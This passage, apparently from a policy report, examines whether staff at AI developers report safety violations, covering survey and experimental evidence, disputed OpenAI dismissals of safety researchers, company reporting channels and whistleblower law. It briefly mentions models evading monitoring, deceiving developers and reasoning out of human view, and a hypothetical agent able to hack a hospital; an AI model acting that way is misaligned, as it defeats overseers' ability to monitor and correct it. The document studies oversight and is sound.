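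Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange avoided most of that difficulty in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), an experiment with university students in Amsterdam. A researcher told each student about a study of sensory deprivation in which earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated, then asked the student to write an enthusiastic statement persuading friends to join. He then left the student alone in a room with complaint forms for an ethics committee and a box to post them in. Another 138 students only heard a description of the situation and predicted what they would do.

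| | Predicted for themselves (138 students) | Actually did (149 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement and did not complain | 4% | 77% |
| Refused but did not complain | 32% | 14% |
| Complained to the committee | 64% | 9% |

The students had no job, salary or reference at stake, so fear of losing one cannot explain why so few complained. They may have felt awkward about defying a researcher, or assumed that the committee already knew. The reporting rate at a workplace could be higher, because employees have months to think it over and know the rules better than a student new to a laboratory. But the experiment is good evidence that people are unreliable at predicting whether they would report wrongdoing. If 90% of an AI developer's staff say they would report a breach, the developer still knows little about how many will.

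*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples, with 18,781 people in total, to study why people report wrongdoing. Personal traits, working conditions and the nature of the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. A policy that makes employees say they are more willing to report may therefore have a much smaller effect on whether they do.

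### Does fear reduce reporting?

A simple comparison of workplaces can suggest that retaliation does no harm. ECI's 2023 American data divide employees by where they work.

| Place of work | Witnesses who reported | Reporters who perceived retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | 59% | 42% |
| On site | 63% | 46% |
| On the road, for example at a client's site | 78% | 74% |

The group with the highest retaliation rate also had the highest reporting rate. ECI observes that the two rates tend to rise and fall together, and suggests that more reporting leads to more retaliation. Another possible explanation is that people on the road saw more serious misconduct, which they felt bound to report and their managers had more reason to hide. Neither explanation implies that punishing people encourages them to report. The retaliation rate covers only people who reported, so it could not be calculated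 for a company where fear kept every witness silent.

To isolate the effect of fear, researchers need something that changes how much workers lose from retaliation without changing the violations. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, used increases in unemployment benefits, which American states set themselves and raise at different times. Higher benefits reduce what a worker loses if fired for complaining, but they do not make a factory more dangerous. After benefits rose, employees made more complaints to regulators about workplace safety.

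This is the best evidence that some witnesses keep quiet because of the harm they expect from retaliation. However, states may change their benefits when the local economy changes, and the economy could itself affect complaints. Benefits also reduce only the loss of pay, so the study does not show how much people fear hostile colleagues or a bad reference. The study covers complaints to a government agency, and expected retaliation may affect reports to a manager differently.

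The direction of the result probably carries over to AI developers better than its size does. A rise in state unemployment benefits would matter little to an engineer with unvested equity worth millions of dollars, but she would care if the company could no longer cancel that equity when she left. If fear of losing a modest wage keeps factory workers from complaining, fear of losing far more money could plausibly keep an engineer quiet too, though she may also have savings that a factory worker lacks.

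Doubt that anyone will act on a report also keeps witnesses quiet. In ECI's 2020 American survey, 35% of employees without management duties said they had not reported an incident because they did not believe anyone would correct it, and about 32% did not trust that the report would stay anonymous. Federal employees told the Merit Systems Protection Board that whether the agency would act on a report mattered more to them than any unpleasant consequence for themselves. These are again people's accounts of their own motives, and it may be easier to tell a pollster that nothing would have changed than to admit being scared.

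If witnesses stay quiet both because they expect no action and because they fear retaliation, addressing only one of these reasons will raise reporting less than hoped. In a hypothetical group of 100 witnesses, 30 expect no action, 20 fear retaliation, 20 believe both and 30 report. Perfect protection against retaliation would persuade 20 more to report, bringing the total to 50. The 20 with both reasons would stay quiet until the company also showed that it acts on reports.

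### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Surveys give rates but few details about how someone comes to report. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 individual cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and spent up to three hours researching each one.

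Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 (57%) definitely suffered retaliation. Another three may have, which would raise the share to 67%, but the record lacks the information to tell. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half, while at least 17% ended up better off.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to have moral motives, often alongside others such as a grudge (at least 33%) or money (27%). Because people have an incentive to describe themselves as principled, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and recorded a motive only where the evidence supported it. They also looked for what had held the whistleblowers back, and found fear of retaliation in at least 43% of cases, doubt that anyone would act in at least 40%, and social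 pressure in at least 47%.

Exactly half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside. By the last report, at least 83% had gone outside. This would be expected if internal reports failed and people then looked for a more independent listener. Other evidence puts the internal share higher. Outten & Golden cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that more than 75% of the insiders who received SEC awards in fiscal year 2021 had first raised their concerns internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew. Even that group leaves out people whose company fixed the problem after the first conversation, since they had no reason to go to the SEC.

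These 30 cases cannot show how often employees report wrongdoing, because all 30 people reported it and the dataset does not count those who saw wrongdoing and said nothing. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and tried to compensate by noting, where they could, what the whistleblowers' silent colleagues had faced.

Relying on famous cases can also distort estimates of the retaliation rate. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people who report wrongdoing suffer retaliation. Because journalists like stories with a victim, 5% of those 300 become well known, compared with 1% of the other 700. Of the 22 famous whistleblowers, 15 suffered retaliation, a rate of 68%, which is more than double the true 30%. The real bias could be larger or smaller, and a sample of 30 adds a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

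The cases still show what can happen to someone who persists. Roughly 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, although whistleblowers are often assumed to be marginal or disgruntled staff. Most worked for organisations with more than 10,000 people. At a frontier developer, the people best placed to know about a serious breach would probably also be senior and well paid.

### What is known about AI developers' staff

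Nobody appears to have published a reporting rate for any AI developer. The closest evidence comes from interviews by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. The Initiative found that many current and former employees of frontier developers did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected reporting to lead to subtle and indirect consequences, not dismissal, which fits ECI's findings on the usual forms of retaliation.

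Those interviews were with an organisation that campaigns for stronger protection, so the people who agreed to them may be more worried than their colleagues. They also described what they expected to happen, which is a poor guide to how people act. The interviews are good evidence that some staff distrust internal reporting, but they do not show how many do or whether distrust has stopped anyone from reporting an actual violation. The disputes that have become public have the same problem as the 30 famous cases, because outsiders do not hear about witnesses who stayed silent.

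As of mid-2025, none of the leading AI developers released the number of reports they receive. Even that number would be ambiguous. Forty reports in a year might come from among 50 witnesses or from among 4,000. A rise from 40 to 80 could mean that violations doubled, or that violations stayed the same and employees trusted the reporting system more.

The reporting rate at AI developers may differ from the 50–70% typical of general surveys. It could be higher because some people took their jobs out of worry about the dangers of AI, and skilled engineers can usually find other work. It could be lower because, as Beri and Baker point out, a whistleblower might give up a lucrative career, and the industry is tightly knit. Someone who reports a manager may meet that manager's friends at their next employer. Violations are also harder to recognise. A nurse who sees a colleague steal drugs knows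 that it is wrong, while an engineer who notices a skipped test may not know whether someone approved an exception. I would not trust anyone's guess about which effects are larger.

Measuring the reporting rate would take an anonymous survey run by someone outside the company, with questions about specific violations in the past year and what the respondent did about them. The small number of witnesses responding would limit its precision. If a developer has 3,000 employees, 5% of them witness a violation and half of those answer, the survey reaches 75 witnesses. An estimated reporting rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 11 points. That would be enough to distinguish a company where most witnesses report from one where few do, but not to detect a modest improvement from one year to the next.

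### The chance that at least one person reports

A low reporting rate need not keep a violation secret if many people know about it, because a single report can be enough. If each of n witnesses independently reports with probability p, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each witness independently has a 5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is 64% with 20 witnesses and 23% with five. The 5% is an illustration, set far below the reporting rates in the surveys to represent a violation that is dangerous to report.

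| Chance that each witness reports | 5 witnesses | 20 witnesses | 50 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The formula gives large conspiracies little chance of staying secret because it assumes that witnesses decide independently. But colleagues share a manager, an employer and stories about what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose half of all teams have a manager who welcomes bad news, and each witness there has a 10% chance of reporting. In the other half, everyone has seen a colleague lose her job for speaking up, and nobody reports. The average chance per witness is still 5%. With 20 witnesses, the chance of at least one report is 44%, while the formula gives 64%. With 100 witnesses it is 50%, while the formula gives over 99%, because extra witnesses make no difference in a team where all of them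 are afraid.

Witnesses may also wait for each other to report. An engineer who knows that 19 colleagues saw the same violation may assume that one of them has already reported it. If that assumption cuts each witness's chance of reporting from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of the 20 reports is only 18%, compared with 23% for five witnesses who each feel responsible and have a 5% chance of reporting.

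Compartmentalised work reduces the number of employees who can recognise a violation. In the earlier example of the skipped test, perhaps 24 people know either that colleagues are using the new model or that its test has not run, but only the four who know both can recognise the violation. If each of those four has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 19%. AI developers have good security reasons to restrict who knows what, but they could have the release tool display whether each model has passed its required tests. All 24 people could then recognise the violation, and the chance of at least one report would rise to 71% if each of them decided independently.

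## Retaliation disputes and internal channels at AI developers

An engineer who reports a violation at a frontier developer may put several million dollars at risk, and if the company later dismisses her, she may never be able to show why. Several disputes between developers and their staff have ended with conflicting accounts and little evidence that outsiders can check. Most of the well-known disputes involve OpenAI. OpenAI may treat critics worse than its rivals do, or its staff may speak more openly and journalists may watch it more closely, so the number of disputes is a poor way to rank companies.

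### What an engineer stands to lose

Developers pay much of an engineer's income in equity, which she earns in instalments as it vests. Suppose a company grants her $4 million of equity over four years and dismisses her after one. She keeps $1 million and loses $3 million, or $9 million if the shares have tripled in value since the grant. The company needs no special contract term for this, because people who leave early normally lose their unvested equity. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff work at will, which means that the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

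Some contracts also let the company cancel equity that has already vested. The engineer could lose her first $1 million too if she criticised the company in public, even years after leaving. Even without such a term, shares in a private company are hard to sell, and former staff often have to wait for the company to organise a sale.

At an AI developer, the evidence of a danger is often a trade secret. In 2026, some safety researchers worried about new model designs that do more of their reasoning internally and write less of it where people can read it. Nobody can explain that worry in detail without discussing the design. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR, except about model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. The exception is reasonable for security,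 but it covers exactly the information an engineer would need to share to explain this concern.

The labour market is also small, with few employers. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had previously worked at Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. An engineer from abroad may also have little time to find another job. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave.

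Proving retaliation is hard because the official reason for a dismissal can be true and still be a pretext. Suppose an engineer reports a skipped test in March, and in June the company dismisses her for sending a work file to her personal email. She did send the file, but if ten colleagues did the same and kept their jobs, that probably wasn't the real reason. To show this, she needs her colleagues' disciplinary records, which the company holds. The uncertainty can also help an employee who deserved to be dismissed, because anyone who has raised a concern can claim it was the cause.

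### OpenAI's disputes from 2024 to early 2026

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to a press report summarised in Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The report did not make clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also claims that OpenAI was punishing him for taking security concerns to the board, and Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, considers this claim credible. It remains unclear whether the document contained anything confidential and whether OpenAI would have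 dismissed someone less critical of the company for sharing it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned the same month. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and had given up equity to stay free to criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. The company then dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreements and released most former employees from them. Nobody disputes that the terms existed or that OpenAI withdrew them, but it is unknown how many people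 kept quiet because of them.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many AI risks come from conduct that is not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes fail. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. The letter did not accuse any company of punishing a particular person.

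In July insiders complained to the SEC that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and published its policy on raising concerns that October, as Transformer recounts. Both positions could be true, because an agreement the company would never enforce can still deter an employee who has only the text to go by. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding.

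In February 2026, press reports said that OpenAI had dismissed an executive in charge of product policy who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation false. Outsiders cannot check either account, and the case concerned a disputed product decision more than a broken safety rule.

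### The dismissals of 1 October 2026

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked at OpenAI on keeping models' chains of thought readable. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model generates while working through a problem, and researchers read it to find out what the model is trying to do. Jasmine Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She also coined "pacing", which became the name for a campaign to slow AI development.

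According to The Wall Street Journal, which gives the fullest account, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal in the summer of 2026 that companies avoid designs that would make models' reasoning harder to read. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt the proposal.

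Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned that METR would get too little access.

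On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

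| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had approval and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI never removed access she no longer needed, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |

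OpenAI's public explanations have been broader than these. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It added that it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling extended beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that by late October OpenAI was describing a "pattern of misconduct". The company had published no details.

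The company had reason to worry about leaks. The Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging one of the company's meeting rooms. An employer may also withhold its investigators' findings for legal reasons or to protect the employees' privacy.

The three say the stated reasons were pretexts. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' thinking, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). All three deny being the source of the Astra leak, and Korbak and colleagues argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their work on an agreement between companies. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

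Balesni has allowed for a less sinister explanation, telling his followers that part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation by suspicious people short of sleep after a difficult summer. If so, the dismissals could have been unfair without being retaliation for anything he said about safety.

### What remains open

It is undisputed that the three had pressed for more safety work, that Korbak had used Signal to communicate with Greenblatt, and that Wang had access to an executive's inbox and opened an email not meant for her. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved Signal but that the app was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access itself. Wang says the company cited her repeated use of that access, so it is unclear what OpenAI objected to in her case.

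Most of the evidence that could settle the dispute is inside the company. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its rules on working with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation, whereas OpenAI calls its policies clear. Dated copies of the rules would show which description is more accurate. Disciplinary records would show whether other staff had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, which matters because Korbak says disappearing messages are considered basic security practice across Silicon Valley. The messages themselves may be gone, in which case neither side can use them to prove whether secrets left the company.

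All three were outspoken advocates of safety. How strongly this suggests a motive depends on who could have committed the alleged offence. In an invented example, a company has 4,000 employees, of whom 400 are outspoken. If it dismissed three people at random, the chance that all three were outspoken would be about one in 1,000. But only staff who deal with outside safety organisations can mishandle information in those dealings. If there are 40 such people and 30 of them are outspoken, the chance rises to 41%. The 400 is close to a real figure, as 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing AI development. OpenAI claims that the misconduct went beyond such contacts. If so, more employees could have committed it, and it would be less likely that all three were outspoken by chance.

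The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two co-authors point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord promising cooperation with outside evaluators. But security staff had examined the phones about a week before the dismissals, so the investigation was under way before the signing. Koch also founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for people in this position.

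The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. This is second-hand, and nobody has counted how many feel that way, but it is plausible. If OpenAI had announced that a named document had gone to an unauthorised person, other staff could avoid doing that. Because the company cited only a "breach of trust", a cautious engineer might avoid outside evaluators altogether.

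Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to publish clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at the company told staff that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, so employees will look for evidence that is harder to fake. The terms of OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors were an early sign of whether it did. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, one of the assessors, may publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

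Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic House members wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to outside groups. They requested answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. OpenAI may find later questions harder to ignore, because Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. A subpoena could require OpenAI to hand over the dated rules and the disciplinary records.

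### What the companies say about their channels

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, sent companies a questionnaire about their whistleblowing policies. It published answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none from Meta. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions. The table shows how the four companies described their own policies. Anthropic had not yet published its policy at the time.

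| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No, but planned | Code of conduct only | No |
| Whom does it protect? | Current employees and contractors | Also former staff, research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower | Same as Anthropic | No answer |
| Does it cover breaches of the safety framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
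| Does it cover misleading outsiders, such as evaluators? | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Who can receive a report? | Board, compliance or risk officer, legal, human resources, an outside party, regulators | No answer | Same as OpenAI, plus a dedicated officer | Includes legal, human resources and regulators |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no specified protection |
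| Are there deadlines? | None | No answer | Reply in 7 days, outcome in 90 | None |

The row on misleading outsiders matters most for audit gaming. An engineer who knows that her company showed an auditor a different system could report it at Anthropic or Google DeepMind under a heading specifically for misleading outsiders. At OpenAI she would have to use another heading, such as pressure to suppress safety concerns. At xAI, which lists only violations of law, she would need to know that the deception was illegal. That category may be broader than it looks, however, because California now fines large developers that breach their own frameworks.

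Investigation deadlines affect whether a report can still do any good. If someone had reported the skipped test in March, an investigation that took the full 90 days allowed at Google DeepMind would have finished well after the test ran in April. OpenAI and xAI have no deadline, so an engineer who hears nothing for two months cannot tell whether anyone is still working on her report.

None of the four companies said that its policy sets out specific remedies for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that their policies define penalties for people who retaliate, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also described a procedure for investigating complaints of retaliation. Penalties may deter future retaliation, but they don't compensate a whistleblower for losses such as unvested equity.

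OpenAI answered that it fully protects disclosure to regulators, journalists and civil society groups when internal channels fail, but it cited only a clause about government agencies that enforce the law. That clause would not cover a conversation with METR, which is not a government agency. xAI said it protected only reports to a competent regulator.

The four companies' answers do not include how often staff use these channels. Koch's initiative asks companies for "Level 2 transparency", which means publishing how many reports they receive and what happens to them. In December 2025 Transformer reported that OpenAI had not committed to this. Anthropic was then preparing to publish its policy, and Transformer reported that it was unclear whether the company would make the commitment when it did. Meta and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, did not respond to questions about publishing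 their policies. Koch said that one AI company, which he would not name, had sent his organisation a legal demand to stop its campaign for publication.

### Why a written policy is weak evidence

The people who write a policy for handling reports are seldom the ones who will have to carry it out. OpenAI lists a board member and an outside party among those who can receive reports. Transformer reports that OpenAI's channels run through the legal team, which would also defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. Both descriptions could be accurate if the board member passes reports to the lawyers for investigation. All four companies told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing function can investigate senior managers without approval, but the institute did not ask in its questionnaire whether any of them had ever done so.

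A ban on retaliation also does not settle the hardest question, which is why someone was dismissed. OpenAI's policy forbids dismissing someone for raising a concern, and OpenAI says it has never done so, but in the October dispute the company and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals. It would help more if someone outside the chain of command, with access to the files, had to review the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a concern.

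Staff may also lack a suitable channel for a particular problem. After OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and he returned, the company commissioned an investigation into what had happened. Employees had no way to share information confidentially with the investigators, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer. OpenAI had not yet published its policy. A general hotline might not have been enough, because employees would have needed to trust that their messages reached the investigators and not the executive under investigation.

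Even a report that reaches the right people may change nothing. According to the House Democrats' letter, which relies on reporting by The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The letter says the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. Constantin notes that OpenAI left the warnings out of an earlier reply to Congress. The warning might never appear in any count of formal reports if the employees simply spoke to their bosses. If they used the official channel, the tests continued even though the executives received the warning.

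California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are correct, a number of employees had violations to report, and documents released in the case may show how many reported them.

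Vague rules make reports easier to dismiss. Stelling and colleagues found that safety frameworks often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto over steps such as pausing development. An engineer who reports that a manager released a model early may be told that someone senior approved it, and she cannot point to a rule showing that this person lacked the authority.

Suppose two developers adopt identical policies, and 60 people at each witness a violation in a year. At the first, 40 of them report it, and the company fixes 20 of the problems. At the second, five report it, and the company fixes none. A rating based on the policies would give both companies the same mark. The statistics that Koch asks for would show the difference in reports and fixes, but not the 55 witnesses at the second company who said nothing.

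## What whistleblower law covers at AI developers

Most American whistleblower laws protect private-sector employees only when they report illegal conduct. Much of what worries staff at AI developers is legal, though some of it breaks a promise the company made. The thirteen signatories of the June 2024 open letter complained about this gap, and lawmakers have since closed part of it.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law, but that statute does not cover private companies. Federal protection for other workers generally applies only to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and AI safety warnings rarely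 fall into these categories. AI engineers therefore rely mostly on state law, so their protection varies with where they work and sometimes with their job.

### Three reports

Three invented reports show how much the laws differ.

- **False statement.** A developer tells California's emergency services office that it tested every model for hacking ability before staff used it. An engineer knows that it skipped one.
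- **Broken promise.** The developer tells regulators nothing, but skips a test that its published safety framework requires.
- **Dangerous plan.** The developer is about to let a new agent run for weeks with nobody reading its logs. Its framework allows this and no American law forbids it, but an engineer believes the agent could break into a hospital's computers and endanger several patients.

The table shows whether each law would protect the engineer from retaliation, assuming her belief is reasonable and she reports to someone the law lists. The last row covers the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Congress has not passed.

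| Law | False statement | Broken promise | Dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (staff who work on serious risks) | Yes | Yes | No, the danger is too small |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 (all employees) | Yes | Yes | No |
| General laws in New York and Illinois | Yes | Yes, if it breaks a law or creates a serious danger | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if it breaches EU law | Perhaps | Perhaps |
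| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Only if it breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed | Same as for the false statement | Probably |

### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harmful theft of model weights, injuries after a company loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The evaluation engineer who should have run the skipped test clearly qualifies, and someone who guards the weights probably does. A programmer on a coding team who sees colleagues using the untested model probably does not. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

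A covered employee can report that the developer has violated SB 53's safety rules. She can also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

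The dangerous plan fails this test because it threatens several patients rather than more than 50. A theft of $2 billion that put nobody in physical danger might fail too, since the danger must be to public health or safety. The engineer's belief can be wrong, as long as she has reasonable cause for it.

SB 53 protects an engineer only if she tells the attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so she would not have this protection if she took her concern only to METR.

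SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. The monthly updates should help safety staff at OpenAI and xAI, whose own policies had no deadlines when the Future of Life Institute asked. But the law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could perhaps comply for a year by saying each month that it is still investigating.

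SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation applies to large developers' violations of its safety rules, not to retaliation. Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, so an employee who suffers retaliation has to bring her own case.

The older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, covers far more people. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the section protects public and private employees who report a violation of any local, state or federal law, either to a government agency or within the company. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The programmer on the coding team can therefore report the broken promise under section 1102.5, even though she is not a covered employee under SB 53. SB 53 expressly preserves that right.

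This protection depends on what the company has promised. Bullock and Arnold warned in 2025 that a whistleblower law limited to breaches of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger even if there has been no violation, but it protects other employees only if they report a violation. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" a test, the programmer has no violation to report when the company skips it.

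In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The final text supports the criticism about eligibility, since most of a developer's staff cannot use the new protections. But "illusion" is too strong for the false statement and the broken promise, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports them. The word fits the dangerous plan much better, because neither law protects a programmer outside the safety teams who reports a danger that breaks no law, even if it could kill thousands of people.

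### New York, Illinois and the European Union

According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the one exception. Illinois appears to be another. Its general whistleblower law, as quoted by Bullock and Arnold, covers a good-faith belief that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The dangerous plan should qualify in both states. However, several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, so many of the people who would need this protection work where these laws do not apply.

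New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not appear to add employee protections of its own. Both it and SB 315 in Illinois help employees indirectly by creating new duties for developers. SB 315 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an engineer there who reports a broken framework commitment can point to a violation of law and need not prove that the danger was serious.

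In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, who can go to a regulator without reporting internally first. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Google DeepMind's stated deadlines are almost identical.

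The Directive covers breaches of EU law, not dangers alone. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, a broad duty that the broken promise or the dangerous plan might breach. It is unclear how far this duty applies to models that a company uses only internally. Giving the European Commission misleading answers to a formal request would also breach the Act, but lying to an office in California would not in itself.

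The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has run an online reporting tool since November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can ask follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox without learning who they are. The tool cannot stop a company from dismissing someone. An engineer needs the employment law of an EU country for that protection, because the Directive works through national laws, and someone employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use one.

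### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors anywhere in the United States, whatever their job. It would protect reports of an "AI violation", defined as a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

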